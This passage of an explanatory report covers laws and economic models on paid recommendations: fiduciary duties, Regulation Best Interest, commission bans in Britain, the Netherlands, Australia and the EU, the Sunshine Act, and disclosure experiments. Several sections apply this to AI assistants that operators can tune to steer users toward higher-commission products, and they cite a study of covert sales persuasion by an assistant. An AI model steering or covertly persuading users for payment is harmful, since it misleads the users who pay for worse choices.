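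The stricter reading fits the words "resulting from" more naturally, but it is very hard to satisfy, because a surgeon can nearly always give a medical reason for choosing a particular implant, just as an assistant can give a good reason for recommending the more expensive flight. Criminal prosecutors avoid this problem because they need to prove only why the company paid. Civil plaintiffs can sometimes avoid it too, by arguing that the provider falsely certified that it complied with the law.

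## Disclosure rules and commission bans in financial advice and medicine

American law is much more lenient towards paid recommendations of investments than of mortgages or medical tests. A fund company may pay the person who recommends its fund, and the rules mostly concern what that person tells the client and how good the advice is. Britain, the Netherlands and Australia ban many of these payments, usually called commissions, and the European Union bans some.

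Suppose a client has $100,000 to invest, and two funds hold nearly the same shares. Fund A charges 0.5% a year and pays nothing to the firm that recommends it. Fund B charges 1.25% and passes 0.75% on to the firm. The client would pay $500 a year for A or $1,250 for B, of which $750 would go to the firm.

### American investment advisers

In the United States, a financial firm's duties depend on whether it is an investment adviser or a broker. An investment adviser charges for advice, often around 1% of the client's savings each year. A broker buys and sells investments for customers, usually for a commission on each trade, and also makes recommendations.

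Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interest ahead of their own. This duty isn't explicit in the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, but the Supreme Court interpreted the Act as imposing it in 1963. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises advisers and brokers, explained its view of the duty in *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019).

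The duty has two parts, care and loyalty. Under the duty of care, the advice must be in the client's best interest, given the client's goals and finances. The duty of loyalty requires an adviser to either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough that the client can give informed consent, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts New Interpretation of Fiduciary Duty*. This applies to anything that might bias the advice "consciously or unconsciously", so an adviser can't defend itself by saying it never thought about the money.

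A firm that already receives payments has not disclosed the conflict if it tells clients only that it "may" receive them. Many firms made this mistake with share classes, which are versions of the same fund with different charges. They put clients in a version that paid the firm a yearly fee, although a cheaper one was available. In March 2019, 79 firms that had reported themselves agreed to return more than $125 million to clients.

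Some conflicts are too complicated for an ordinary client to judge. An adviser who doubts that a client can give informed consent must eliminate the conflict or reduce it until consent is possible, as JD Supra explains. Adviser and client can agree to narrow the relationship, but they can't waive the adviser's duty altogether.

An adviser could therefore disclose the $750, get the client's consent, and still break the law by recommending fund B. Consent addresses only the duty of loyalty. Under the duty of care, an adviser who knows about fund A would still need a reason why B is worth another $750 a year to the client.

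### American brokers

Brokers used to need only a reasonable basis for believing that an investment was suitable for the customer. Funds A and B would both have met that standard. The SEC adopted a stricter one, Regulation Best Interest, in June 2019, and brokers have had to comply since 30 June 2020. The House had passed an amendment that would have stopped the SEC from spending money on the rule, but Congress left the amendment out of the final budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)* (2020).

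Under the regulation, a broker who makes a recommendation to an individual must act in that person's best interest at that time and must not put the broker's own interest first. The broker must consider cost but doesn't have to recommend the cheapest product. The regulation doesn't define "best interest". The duty ends with the recommendation unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account.

The regulation is more precise about conflicts. The brokerage must have written policies that find its conflicts and treat them according to type:

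| Conflict | Example | What the brokerage must do |
|---|---|---|
| The firm itself earns more from some products | A fund company shares its revenue with the brokerage | Disclose it or eliminate it |
| The firm recommends from a limited range | Brokers may offer only the firm's own funds | Disclose the limit, and prevent it from leading to recommendations that put the firm first |
| An individual broker earns more from some recommendations | A higher commission for selling certain funds | Disclose it and reduce it |
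| A contest, quota or bonus rewards sales of specific securities within a limited period | A holiday for whoever sells most of one fund in March | Eliminate it |

The duty to eliminate incentives covers only those tied to "specific securities or specific types of securities", according to the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A brokerage can therefore still reward whoever brings in the most new money over a year. The duty on limited product ranges is stricter than plain disclosure, and the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on conflicts gives the sale of in-house products as an example.

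The duty to reduce a conflict covers only incentives for individual brokers, as the industry association SIFMA points out in *Regulation Best Interest*. If the brokerage keeps the $750 from fund B and pays its brokers the same salary whatever they recommend, it only has to disclose the payment to comply with the conflict rules. The SEC had reason to worry most about the person talking to the customer, but a language model has no salary or bonus. Under a rule of this design, most of an assistant's conflicts would therefore belong to the firm, and customers would depend almost entirely on the duty of care.

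Brokers and advisers must also give individual clients a relationship summary, known as Form CRS. It is limited to two pages, or four for a firm that is both a broker and an adviser. It describes the firm's services, fees, conflicts and legal duties, and states whether the firm has a disciplinary record. It also lists questions for the client to ask, including one about how conflicts might affect them. Existing firms had to file their first summaries by 30 June 2020, according to WilmerHale (2019).

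The summary explains how a firm makes money in general, but it doesn't disclose that this recommendation earns the firm $750 a year more than another would have. A client can learn from it that conflicts exist, but not whether one of them affected the advice.

### Britain, the Netherlands and Australia

Britain's financial regulator banned commission on investment advice through a reform called the Retail Distribution Review, which took effect on 31 December 2012. A firm that advises individuals on investments may no longer take commission on new business from the companies whose products it recommends, whether or not it describes itself as independent. Under this ban, Fund B's manager could not pay the firm its 0.75% commission.

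The client and the adviser agree on a fee instead. The client can still have the fund or pension company deduct the fee from the investment and pass it to the adviser, but the company no longer sets the amount.

Fund platforms are websites where people compare, buy and hold funds. Fund managers used to pay them out of the funds' annual charges, which gave platforms a reason to promote the funds that paid most. The regulator later banned these payments, starting with new business in April 2014 and adding existing holdings in April 2016. The ban also protects people who choose funds without an adviser. Platforms resemble AI assistants more closely than advisers do, because they show products to users who make the final choice themselves.

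The British ban on adviser commission doesn't apply to mortgages, ordinary life cover or other insurance such as home and car policies. Advisers could also keep receiving yearly commission on investments they sold before the ban. Fees can create conflicts too. An adviser who charges 1% a year on investments loses $1,000 a year if a client uses $100,000 to pay off a mortgage instead of investing it, so the adviser still has a reason to recommend investing. Advisers could also charge for advice on giving up a guaranteed workplace pension only if the client went ahead, until the regulator banned this in most cases in 2020.

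In the years before the Netherlands banned some commissions, Dutch insurers sold millions of investment-linked policies with high and poorly explained charges. In January 2013 the country banned commissions on mortgages, life insurance, private pensions and disability insurance. A year later it extended the ban to investment services for individuals, including sales without advice. Commissions on simpler insurance, such as car and travel policies, remain legal.

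The Dutch rules also apply to banks and insurers that sell their own products, requiring them to charge customers separately for advice. No outside company pays these firms a commission, but without this requirement they could offer advice free and recover its cost through the product's price, making independent advisers look expensive.

Australia's Future of Financial Advice reforms became mandatory in July 2013. They ban "conflicted remuneration", which means any benefit that could reasonably be expected to influence the advice a firm or adviser gives to an individual client. The definition covers money, shares, trips and bonuses for reaching a sales volume. Like "thing of value" in American mortgage law, it still covers a commission if a company renames it. The reforms also require advisers to act in the client's best interest.

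Because the definition was so broad, the exceptions mattered more. Australia exempted general insurance and basic bank products. It also let advisers keep commissions under arrangements that predated the reforms until January 2021, when it ended this exemption after a public inquiry into misconduct in the financial industry.

Life insurance commissions remain legal, but since 2020 they have been capped at 60% of the first year's premium and 20% of each later year's. On a policy that costs A$2,000 a year, an adviser can receive at most A$1,200 in the first year and A$400 a year afterwards. The cap gives advisers less reason to move clients to a new policy every few years, but a new policy still pays three times as much as a renewal.

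The reforms did not cover mortgage brokers. The same inquiry recommended that borrowers, rather than lenders, pay brokers, but the government declined, and lenders still pay them commission. Since January 2021, though, brokers have had to act in the borrower's best interest.

### The European Union's partial ban

The European Union calls these payments inducements. Its main law on investment services, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. Article 24 bans inducements for firms that tell clients their advice is independent and for firms that manage a client's portfolio and make the decisions themselves. These firms must pass on to the client any money they receive for those services from anyone other than the client. Small non-monetary benefits are exempt if they improve the service and the firm discloses them.

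All other investment firms may keep a commission only if it is "designed to enhance the quality" of the service, it does not impair the firm's duty to act in the client's best interest, and the firm discloses beforehand the amount or how it calculates the amount. Firms also may not use pay or sales targets that give staff a reason to recommend one product when another would suit the client better.

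The main weakness is that firms choose their own label. A bank that never calls its advice independent could keep the $750 from fund B, as long as it gave the client something in return, such as a yearly check that the investment still suits them. The check may be useful to the client, but the bank would still earn more from B than from A.

Member states may go further in exceptional cases, which allows national bans like the Dutch one. The European Commission considered a ban for the whole Union but dropped the idea after several governments, including Germany's, objected. In May 2023, as part of its Retail Investment Strategy, it proposed a narrower ban, on commissions for sales made without advice. Customers would no longer have paid for advice they never received, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels proposes better deal for retail investors* (2023).

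The European Parliament's economic committee deleted even this ban in March 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states, did the same that June, according to the Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*. In December 2025, negotiators agreed on a weaker package that would have required firms to apply a new test to show that inducements served their clients, and to check that products were worth their cost. The law firm Linklaters noted that the deal would also have let member states impose their own bans.

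Parliament voted the directive down by 300 to 286 on 12 November 2026, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*. Its approval of the deal was supposed to be a formality. Most left-wing, Green and Social Democratic members voted against, as did parts of other groups, for conflicting reasons. The German Social Democrat René Repasi criticised the lack of a commission ban and said the new cost information would have overwhelmed consumers. The conservative Markus Ferber thought the package added yet another layer of rules.

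Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Social Democrat who voted no, argued in APA-OTS's *SPÖ-Regner* (2026) that expensive products often pay higher commissions and that a full ban would remove the conflict most effectively. She also complained that even a partial ban had failed to win a majority. The fund industry had also lobbied for rejection. The consultant Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter sharply critical of the industry, reported that the investor group Better Finance considered even the diluted deal better than existing law. If that is right, members who wanted stronger protection helped bring about a worse result by their own standards, at least for now.

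The rejection also stopped a rule about paid recommendations on social media. The rule would have required influencers to disclose their deals with the makers of the financial products they promote, according to Renew Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement from the liberal group that led the negotiations.

*Plenary round-up* (2026), from the Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that the file is now with the Council. According to Mulder, a paper circulating in early December proposed to save the directive by dropping the test for inducements and the yearly statement of what commissions had cost the client. Meanwhile, MiFID II's partial ban stays in force.

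### The SEC's proposal for predictive software

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for conflicts of interest built into software. Brokers and advisers were using programs that learn from customers' behaviour to decide which investments to show them and when to send notifications. Regulation Best Interest covers software's recommendations, but an app's design can also influence customers without recommending anything. The SEC wanted to stop firms from using such technology in ways that benefited the firms and harmed investors, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025).

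A firm would have had to take three steps:

1. Examine each program that interacts with investors, and test it before first use and regularly afterwards, to find out whether it takes the firm's own interest into account.
2. Determine whether the program puts that interest ahead of the investor's.
3. If it does, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

Suppose a program scores each fund out of 100 for how well it suits the client, then adds one point for every $50 a year the firm earns from it. Fund A suits the client better and starts with 90 points. Fund B starts with 80, gains 15 because it earns the firm $750 a year, and wins with 95. Telling clients about the revenue points would not have been enough. The firm could have eliminated the conflict by deleting those points, which would put A first, or perhaps neutralised it by using revenue only to break ties, so that a worse fund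 never overtakes a better one.

The conflict in this example is easy to spot because it is a visible line in a formula. A program trained to increase revenue can favour fund B without any such line, and the firm would then have to test the program's recommendations to find the bias. The SEC did not intend to exempt firms that couldn't explain how their own software worked.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal, and the industry strongly opposed it. Critics most often objected that it was too broad. Its definition covered almost any calculation that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, which critics said could include a spreadsheet. The Insured Retirement Institute, which represents companies that sell retirement products, complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.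 Others argued that existing duties were enough and that the SEC was abandoning disclosure, the traditional basis of American securities law.

The complaint about breadth was justified, but the SEC could have answered it by narrowing the definition. The argument that existing duties were enough is weaker, because those duties often let a brokerage simply disclose a conflict that is the firm's rather than an individual broker's.

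The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others, without holding a final vote. It stated in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) that any future rule would have to start from a new proposal. The withdrawn rule would have applied only to registered brokers and advisers, so it would not have covered a general assistant that recommended laptops or hotels.

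### Publishing payments to doctors

In medicine, Congress added public disclosure to the bans on kickbacks. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the 2010 health care reform, requires companies to report what they give to doctors, who do not have to report anything themselves. It applies to makers of drugs, medical devices and supplies that Medicare, Medicaid or the children's health programme pays for, and to certain organisations that buy supplies for groups of hospitals.

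Companies originally had to report payments they made to doctors and teaching hospitals. Congress later extended the requirement to payments made from 2021 onward to physician assistants, nurse practitioners and several other kinds of advanced practice nurse. Unlisted companies must also report shares that doctors or their close relatives own in them.

For each payment, the company reports the recipient's name, the amount, date, form and purpose (such as a meal, travel, a talk, consulting or research), and any drug or device concerned. The original rules exempted payments under $10 unless they totaled more than $100 in a year, and both limits rise with inflation. Free samples for patients are also exempt.

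Companies report each year's payments by the end of the following March. Doctors then have 45 days to check the entries and dispute mistakes. The government publishes the data by 30 June in Open Payments, a searchable online database that opened in September 2014. A company that fails to report a payment faces a fine of $1,000 to $10,000, or up to $100,000 if it did so knowingly, and these amounts have risen with inflation.

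The federal law behind Open Payments doesn't require doctors to tell patients about payments, so a patient has to know that the database exists and look the doctor up. The payment may also appear long after the treatment, since a meal in January 2026 need not be listed until June 2027. But unlike a doctor's own disclosure, the database gives the patient an exact figure that the doctor had no chance to play down, and lets the patient compare it with what other doctors received.

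People other than patients can also use the database. A journalist can find the best-paid surgeons in a state, and a prosecutor can look for doctors who received large consulting fees from the maker of a device they often use. Researchers can match payments with prescriptions, which would be impossible if each doctor told only their own patients. A reported payment can still be an illegal kickback.

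California has tried to combine the two kinds of disclosure. Since 2023, most doctors there have had to give patients a notice at the first visit that explains where to find the Open Payments database. The notice doesn't have to state whether the patient's own doctor is listed in it.

The Sunshine Act also covers only payments to listed recipients, such as doctors and teaching hospitals. Purdue did not have to report paying Practice Fusion for the pain alert, because Practice Fusion was a software company. Congress wrote the law assuming that drug companies influence prescribing by paying prescribers.

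The table compares the types of rule in home buying, finance and medicine. Many laws combine several of them.

| Type of rule | Examples | May the recipient keep the payment? | What an enforcer must usually show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with exceptions | Section 8 of RESPA, Anti-Kickback Statute, Stark law | Only under an exception or safe harbour | A payment tied to referrals, and under the Anti-Kickback Statute also intent | Companies disguise referral fees as payment for work or as returns on shares |
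| Commission ban | Britain, the Netherlands and Australia; in the EU, independent advice and portfolio management | No, the client pays for the service | That the firm kept a payment from a product provider | Exempt products, and fees that reward advice to invest more |
| Duty of care | Advisers' fiduciary duty, Regulation Best Interest, Australia's best-interest duty | Yes, unless another rule forbids it | That the advice was not in this client's interest | The adviser can usually give a plausible reason for the recommendation |
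| Disclosure to the client | Relationship summary, advisers' disclosure of conflicts, EU disclosure of inducements | Yes, unless another rule forbids it | That the client received no disclosure or an inadequate one | The client has to work out how the payment affected the advice |
| Disclosure to the public | Sunshine Act and Open Payments | Yes, unless another rule forbids it | That the company failed to report a payment | The patient has to look it up, and payments to unlisted recipients stay hidden |

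## What economic theory predicts about disclosure and bans

A legislator choosing between disclosure and a ban has to predict how sellers, advisers and clients will respond. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) presents the standard model of those responses, developed with financial advisers and doctors in mind.

### A model of paid advice

A client has to choose between products A and B, only one of which is suitable. The client has no idea which, but the adviser, after asking some questions, believes it is A with probability q. The sellers pay the adviser a commission of t_A on a sale of A or t_B on a sale of B. The adviser also values a suitable match at w dollars, whether out of conscience, fear of a fine or hope of future business.

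Recommending A is worth t_A + qw to the adviser, and recommending B is worth t_B + (1 − q)w. The adviser therefore recommends A when

q > 1/2 − (t_A − t_B)/(2w).

With equal commissions, the cutoff is 0.50, and the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the client. Now suppose w is $50 and A pays $20 more than B. The cutoff falls to 0.5 − 20/100 = 0.30, so the adviser recommends A even when it has only a 35% chance of suiting the client. If q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a fifth of all clients fall between 0.30 and 0.50, and the adviser recommends A to them all, although B is more likely to suit them.

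The harm is smaller than "a fifth" suggests, because these are the close calls. Even an unbiased adviser is often unsure and leaves 25% of clients with the wrong product, and the $20 gap raises that share to 29%. The harm grows faster than the gap. A $40 gap raises the share to 41%, and at $50, where the gap equals w, the adviser recommends A to everyone.

Only the difference between the two commissions biases advice on whether to choose A or B. If both sellers pay $100, the adviser has no financial reason to favor either product, but still has one to recommend buying, since the adviser earns nothing if the customer doesn't buy. Inderst and Ottaviani analyze that case in a companion article, *Financial Advice* (2012).

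### Clients who discount the advice, and clients who don't

Say the suitable product is worth $200 to the client and the unsuitable one $100. An unbiased recommendation is right 75% of the time, so following it is worth $175. With the cutoff at 0.30, a recommendation of A is right only 65% of the time and is worth $165. A recommendation of B becomes more credible because the adviser gave up $20 to make it. It is right 85% of the time and is worth $185.

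If clients can see the commissions, A's seller has to pay the extra $20 and also cut its price by $10. Sellers respond by paying less, and Inderst and Ottaviani prove that disclosure lowers both commissions. When commissions are secret, wary clients still assume that sellers pay commissions, so they trust the advice less. But a seller who pays less than clients expect can't charge more for its product, because clients can't see the lower commission. The seller can't easily prove it either, because many favours and trips can stand in for cash.

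If the two products also cost the same to provide, the sellers end up paying equal commissions. Advice is then unbiased with or without disclosure, and disclosing the commissions only makes them smaller.

Naive clients believe the advice is unbiased whatever the sellers pay the adviser, so they go on paying $175 for a recommendation worth $165. Inderst and Ottaviani use this to explain why so few clients pay for advice directly. For example, a firm might drop its $5 advice fee and add $10 to the price of a product that the client can either buy or leave. A naive client expects to hear "buy" half the time, and so expects to pay an extra $5 on average, the same as the old fee. With the cutoff at 0.30, the adviser says "buy" to 70% of clients, so clients pay an extra $7 on average, and the adviser and seller share the additional $2. Competition doesn't remove the practice because a rival who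 charges openly for advice looks more expensive.

Disclosure should help naive clients if it makes them aware of the adviser's conflict of interest. Experiments can test whether people actually discount advice once they know of the conflict. If they don't, Inderst and Ottaviani accept that caps or bans may be necessary.

### How a commission can improve advice

A ban sets both commissions to zero and returns the cutoff to 0.50. That gives the best fit but doesn't account for what the products cost to provide. Suppose A costs $20 less to provide than B. For a client with q = 0.45, B is the better fit by $10 on average, which is less than its extra cost. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the adviser should recommend A whenever q is above 0.40.

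The adviser has no reason to consider costs unless the commissions reflect them. They do to some extent, because the seller with lower costs earns more on each sale and can afford a higher commission. In this example, a $10 gap between the commissions produces exactly the right cutoff. The losses below are averages per client, measured against the best possible cutoff, and they treat w as a fine that someone else receives.

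| Extra commission on A | Cutoff | Clients with the wrong product | Loss if costs are equal | Loss if A costs $20 less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, as under a ban | 0.50 | 25% | $0 | $1 |
| $10 | 0.40 | 26% | $1 | $0 |
| $20 | 0.30 | 29% | $4 | $1 |
| $40 | 0.10 | 41% | $16 | $9 |

If A costs $20 less, banning a $10 gap does harm and banning a $20 gap makes no difference overall. If costs are equal, banning either gap is clearly beneficial.

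Disclosure can do harm in the same way, because it reduces the low-cost seller's commissions most. That seller has more customers, so it loses more when they all insist on a lower price. In the model, the low-cost seller always sells too little under disclosure. Without disclosure, it sells too little if advisers care a lot about suitability (high w) and too much if they care little (low w), so disclosure reduces welfare in the first case and raises it in the second.

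Inderst and Ottaviani also argue that, without disclosure, sellers can charge more when an adviser is better informed, and competition leads them to pass the increase on to the adviser as commission. Disclosure weakens this reward for expertise, so advisers invest less in learning about the products.

These results are correct but easy to overstate. "Welfare" here is the total for sellers, advisers and clients, and sellers in the model set prices so high that wary clients get none of it. A ban can therefore lower welfare without making those clients worse off. The model also assumes that different products suit different clients. Inderst and Ottaviani say explicitly that it doesn't cover an adviser whose job is to help clients avoid needlessly high fees. The model therefore doesn't cover Fund B, the more expensive of two nearly identical funds, or the $250 flight to Lisbon. In both cases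 the higher commission came with a higher price, and nothing suggests that the product cost less to provide.

Percentage commissions make that pattern more likely. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) analyses a platform that earns commissions and advertising fees, and finds that it can raise the average price people pay, either because sellers charge more or because purchases shift towards more expensive products.

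### Who pays once commissions are gone

After a ban on commissions, someone still has to pay for advice, and that would most likely be the client. Little changes for wary clients, who knew the price included a commission. Naive clients, who thought the advice was free, see a new charge. Inderst and Ottaviani note that a fee is also a certain loss, while clients pay a commission only if they buy, so loss-averse people may prefer a commission even when it costs more. According to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, retail investors do tend to prefer commissions.

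Commissions can also benefit small clients because large clients subsidise them. If advice costs $300 to give and the commission is 1%, someone investing $100,000 pays $1,000 and someone investing $10,000 pays $100, so the larger investor subsidises the smaller one. A flat fee of $300 would end the subsidy and take 3% of the smaller investment.

For assistants, the nearest equivalent is a choice between advertising and subscriptions. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopoly operator that sets the quality, advertising and price of each plan. In the model, advertising lets the operator offer a useful service to people who would get none if subscriptions were the only income. But it can hurt premium subscribers who see no advertisements, because it makes the middle plans a worse alternative and so lets the operator charge more for the same premium service. In some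 settings, a moderate limit on advertising is better for users as a group than either a ban or no limit, because it keeps some of the revenue that pays for quality. This result depends on the assumption that better answers make advertising more valuable, which the paper bases on how the platforms behave and does not test.

### Owning the adviser instead of paying a commission

A ban on commissions usually covers payments from one company to another. A seller that buys the advice firm doesn't need to pay commissions. It can set sales targets or promote the staff who sell its own products, and the advice then reflects the seller's whole profit on A. Ownership can therefore bias advice more than the commission it replaces. With a profit of $40 a sale and w still at $50, the cutoff is 0.10, compared with 0.30 under the $20 commission.

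Owning an advice firm works best for a seller large enough to keep the firm busy, when the law doesn't restrict internal pay and clients don't know or care who owns their adviser. Inderst and Ottaviani warn that caps and disclosure rules may favour such sellers over independent advisers. The Dutch rule that banks must charge separately for advice removes part of this advantage. Australia's reforms seem to have left much of it in place. Money Management reported a regulator's preliminary analysis, which found that most client money at integrated firms still went into related products.

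*A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) shows that when an adviser belongs to one of two sellers, how much biased advice hurts clients depends on what the sellers compete on. If they compete on price, the favoured seller can rely on the adviser for customers, so it offers a worse deal. Bias then always harms clients, and warning them or breaking up the company can help. If the sellers compete mainly on quality, as free websites do, extra customers give the favoured seller more reason to improve, and clients sometimes gain. Most shopping questions look more like the first case.

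A contract can also have the same effect as ownership. In Peitz and Sobolev's *Inflated Recommendations* (2025), an intermediary that fixes its recommendation policy and its fee in advance reaches the same outcome as a single company that owns both the product and the advice. Banning sellers from owning assistants would therefore not be enough to prevent that outcome.

### What changes when the adviser is an assistant

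A human adviser judges one client at a time, whereas an assistant applies a policy set by its operator to millions of users. If a million users each make one purchase and the cutoff is 0.30, the assistant steers 200,000 of them, which earns the operator an extra $4 million. Another 40,000 users end up with the wrong product. This costs the operator $50 per user, or $2 million in total, so steering is still profitable, while the users lose $4 million. The same policy can produce different answers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots often change the products they recommend when someone repeats a request, so a user can't learn much about the policy from one answer.

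Setting the policy in advance also lets a company choose how often to recommend a product to people it doesn't suit. In an example that fits Peitz and Sobolev's model, a product costs $75 to make. Picky shoppers value it at $110 if it suits them and $30 if it doesn't, which are equally likely. Everyone else values it at $80. If picky shoppers are a small enough minority, the company does best to charge $80 and recommend the product to every picky shopper it suits and to 60% of those it doesn't. Its recommendations are then right 62.5% of the time, so the product is worth exactly $80 on average to a picky shopper who gets one. Banning the false recommendations helps if the price stays at $80, but it can backfire if the company raises the price to $110 and stops selling to everyone else.

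Transparency also has different effects when the platform has a fixed policy to disclose. Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, study a platform that earns more on one of two products and chooses which to show first. If shoppers don't understand the ranking rule, the platform does best by always showing the more profitable product first. If they do understand it, the platform can gain by making the top position informative, because shoppers who trust it stop looking and buy. Transparency helps shoppers who thought the more profitable product might well suit them. It can hurt those who doubted it, because the platform may then show them the worse match first to keep them searching, and some don't have time to search. Transparency raises the platform's expected commissions in this model, whereas disclosure lowers them in Inderst and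 Ottaviani's. Shoppers in the first model learn the ranking rule, while clients in the second learn the size of the payment, so lawmakers who require one kind of disclosure can't count on the effects of the other.

The argument that commissions reward effort is much weaker for AI assistants than for human advisers. A human adviser might need an afternoon to compare ten more laptops, while an assistant can do it at very little cost to its operator. Building a good model is expensive, so revenue still matters for overall quality, but the operator doesn't need one laptop maker to pay more than another to get the comparison done.

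Reputation is also a weaker check. In one version of Inderst and Ottaviani's model, advisers avoid unsuitable sales because a single one would become public and end their business. But Kramer and Feasey (2020) point out that biased and unbiased matches on platforms can be very hard to tell apart, even afterwards. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant's sales persuasion worked largely without people noticing. If a lost user costs the operator $500, but only one wrong recommendation in fifty drives a user away, w is $10. The $20 commission gap is then enough for the assistant to recommend A to everybody. The theoretical case against disclosure also fails when w is low. According to Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, an article about the model, disclosure is good policy when an adviser's future reputation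 doesn't matter.

A human adviser's w comes from character and circumstances, but an AI assistant's operator can choose it, through training or through the rule that selects answers. *Sponsored Question Answering* (Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) proposes a system that adds each answer's usefulness to the user to the advertiser's bid and shows the answer with the highest total. An answer worth 8 to the user with a bid of 5 beats one worth 10 with a bid of 2. Doubling the usefulness scores before adding the bids would reverse the result. Other designs offer similar controls. The method in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) raises or lowers a brand's presence in the answers by a predictable amount, and the one in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) screens out advertisements that would lower the answer's quality too much relative to what the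 advertiser pays.

An operator could set w, the weight its assistant gives to suitable advice, higher than any human adviser would, or lower it after a bad quarter. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, w limits how much sellers can influence advice by paying commissions, but an assistant's operator both sets w and collects the commissions. A fine for steering would make a higher w more profitable, provided that someone can prove the steering.

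## Laboratory experiments on disclosing a conflict of interest

Whether disclosure protects naive clients depends on how much they discount the advice and whether advisers change their advice once clients know about the conflict of interest. Psychologists and economists have tested both in experiments that give participants a financial incentive to mislead strangers.

### Coin jars and house prices

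The best-known experiment is reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes it in detail. In it, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University guessed how much money was in jars of coins. Estimators, who stood in for clients, saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, which went to an estimator who didn't know them.

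An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing for a guess more than $5 off. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted accurate guesses too. The other advisers had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. Only some estimators saw a note about this conflict, in large type under the advice.

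Advisers also wrote down what they honestly thought each jar was worth, for a small bonus, so the experimenters could measure how much they exaggerated. Their advice exceeded this estimate by an average of $0.82 when they wanted accuracy, $3.32 when they had a secret conflict of interest, and $7.10 when the conflict was disclosed.

In a second experiment, 261 people estimated what four houses near the campus had sold for. Advisers had extra information, including recent sale prices nearby. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand.

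| Average result | Adviser wants an accurate guess | Adviser wants a high guess, secretly | Adviser wants a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: advice (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Coins: estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
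| Houses: advice (true average about $190,000) | about $204,500 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: estimator's guess | about $203,000 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

With disclosure, the average guess in the coin experiment was almost exactly right, but individual errors were larger. Most students underestimated the jars, so exaggerated advice moved the average guess towards the truth even as the guesses became more scattered. The drop in earnings from $1.59 to $1.25 was on the edge of statistical significance. On its own, this experiment is fairly weak evidence that disclosure hurts clients, but good evidence that it changed the advice.

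The house experiment is stronger because advisers who wanted accurate guesses were roughly right about the prices, so discounting inflated advice improved the estimates. Estimators took about $25,600 off the advice when the conflict was disclosed, compared with $11,200 when it wasn't. But advice was also about $19,000 higher with disclosure, which was more than the extra discount, and estimators earned over a third less. The average guess rose too, though that difference could be due to chance. If advisers had kept their advice at $236,138, the level without disclosure, and estimators had still taken off $25,600, the average guess would have been about $10,000 lower than without disclosure. This somewhat overstates the benefit, since part of the extra discount was probably a reaction to more extreme advice. Even so, most of the harm came from how advisers responded to disclosure.

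Estimators learned the true values after some rounds in both experiments, but this didn't noticeably help them. The experiments were short, and Cain accepts that longer experience might help. Cain also expects disclosure to work for institutional investors and others who often deal with advisers who have a conflict of interest.

### Why advisers exaggerate and clients discount too little

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The first is strategic, in that advisers can exaggerate to make up for how much they expect clients to discount the advice. The second is moral licensing, the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. An adviser who has warned the client may feel that misleading the client is now acceptable.

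Clients find it hard to know how much to discount an adviser's advice, because they have to guess how tempting the money is and how honest the adviser is. People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, a tendency called anchoring. In one test that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no measurable difference.

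Moral licensing has replicated poorly in recent tests. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew a random sample of published experiments and repeated them online with two and a half times as many people. Of 25 findings, 73% had originally shown licensing, but only 8% did so in the replications. In 20%, people who had done something good then behaved better, and 72% showed no effect. Don Moore, a co-author of the coin-jar experiment, helped run the project. The replications tested licensing in general, for example by having people recall a good deed or buy a green product, and did not test disclosure.

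*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), which pools 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, offers an explanation. It finds licensing when other people were watching but none when nobody was, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If that is right, people use a good deed more to protect their reputation than to quiet their conscience. A disclosure would serve that purpose well because the client sees it.

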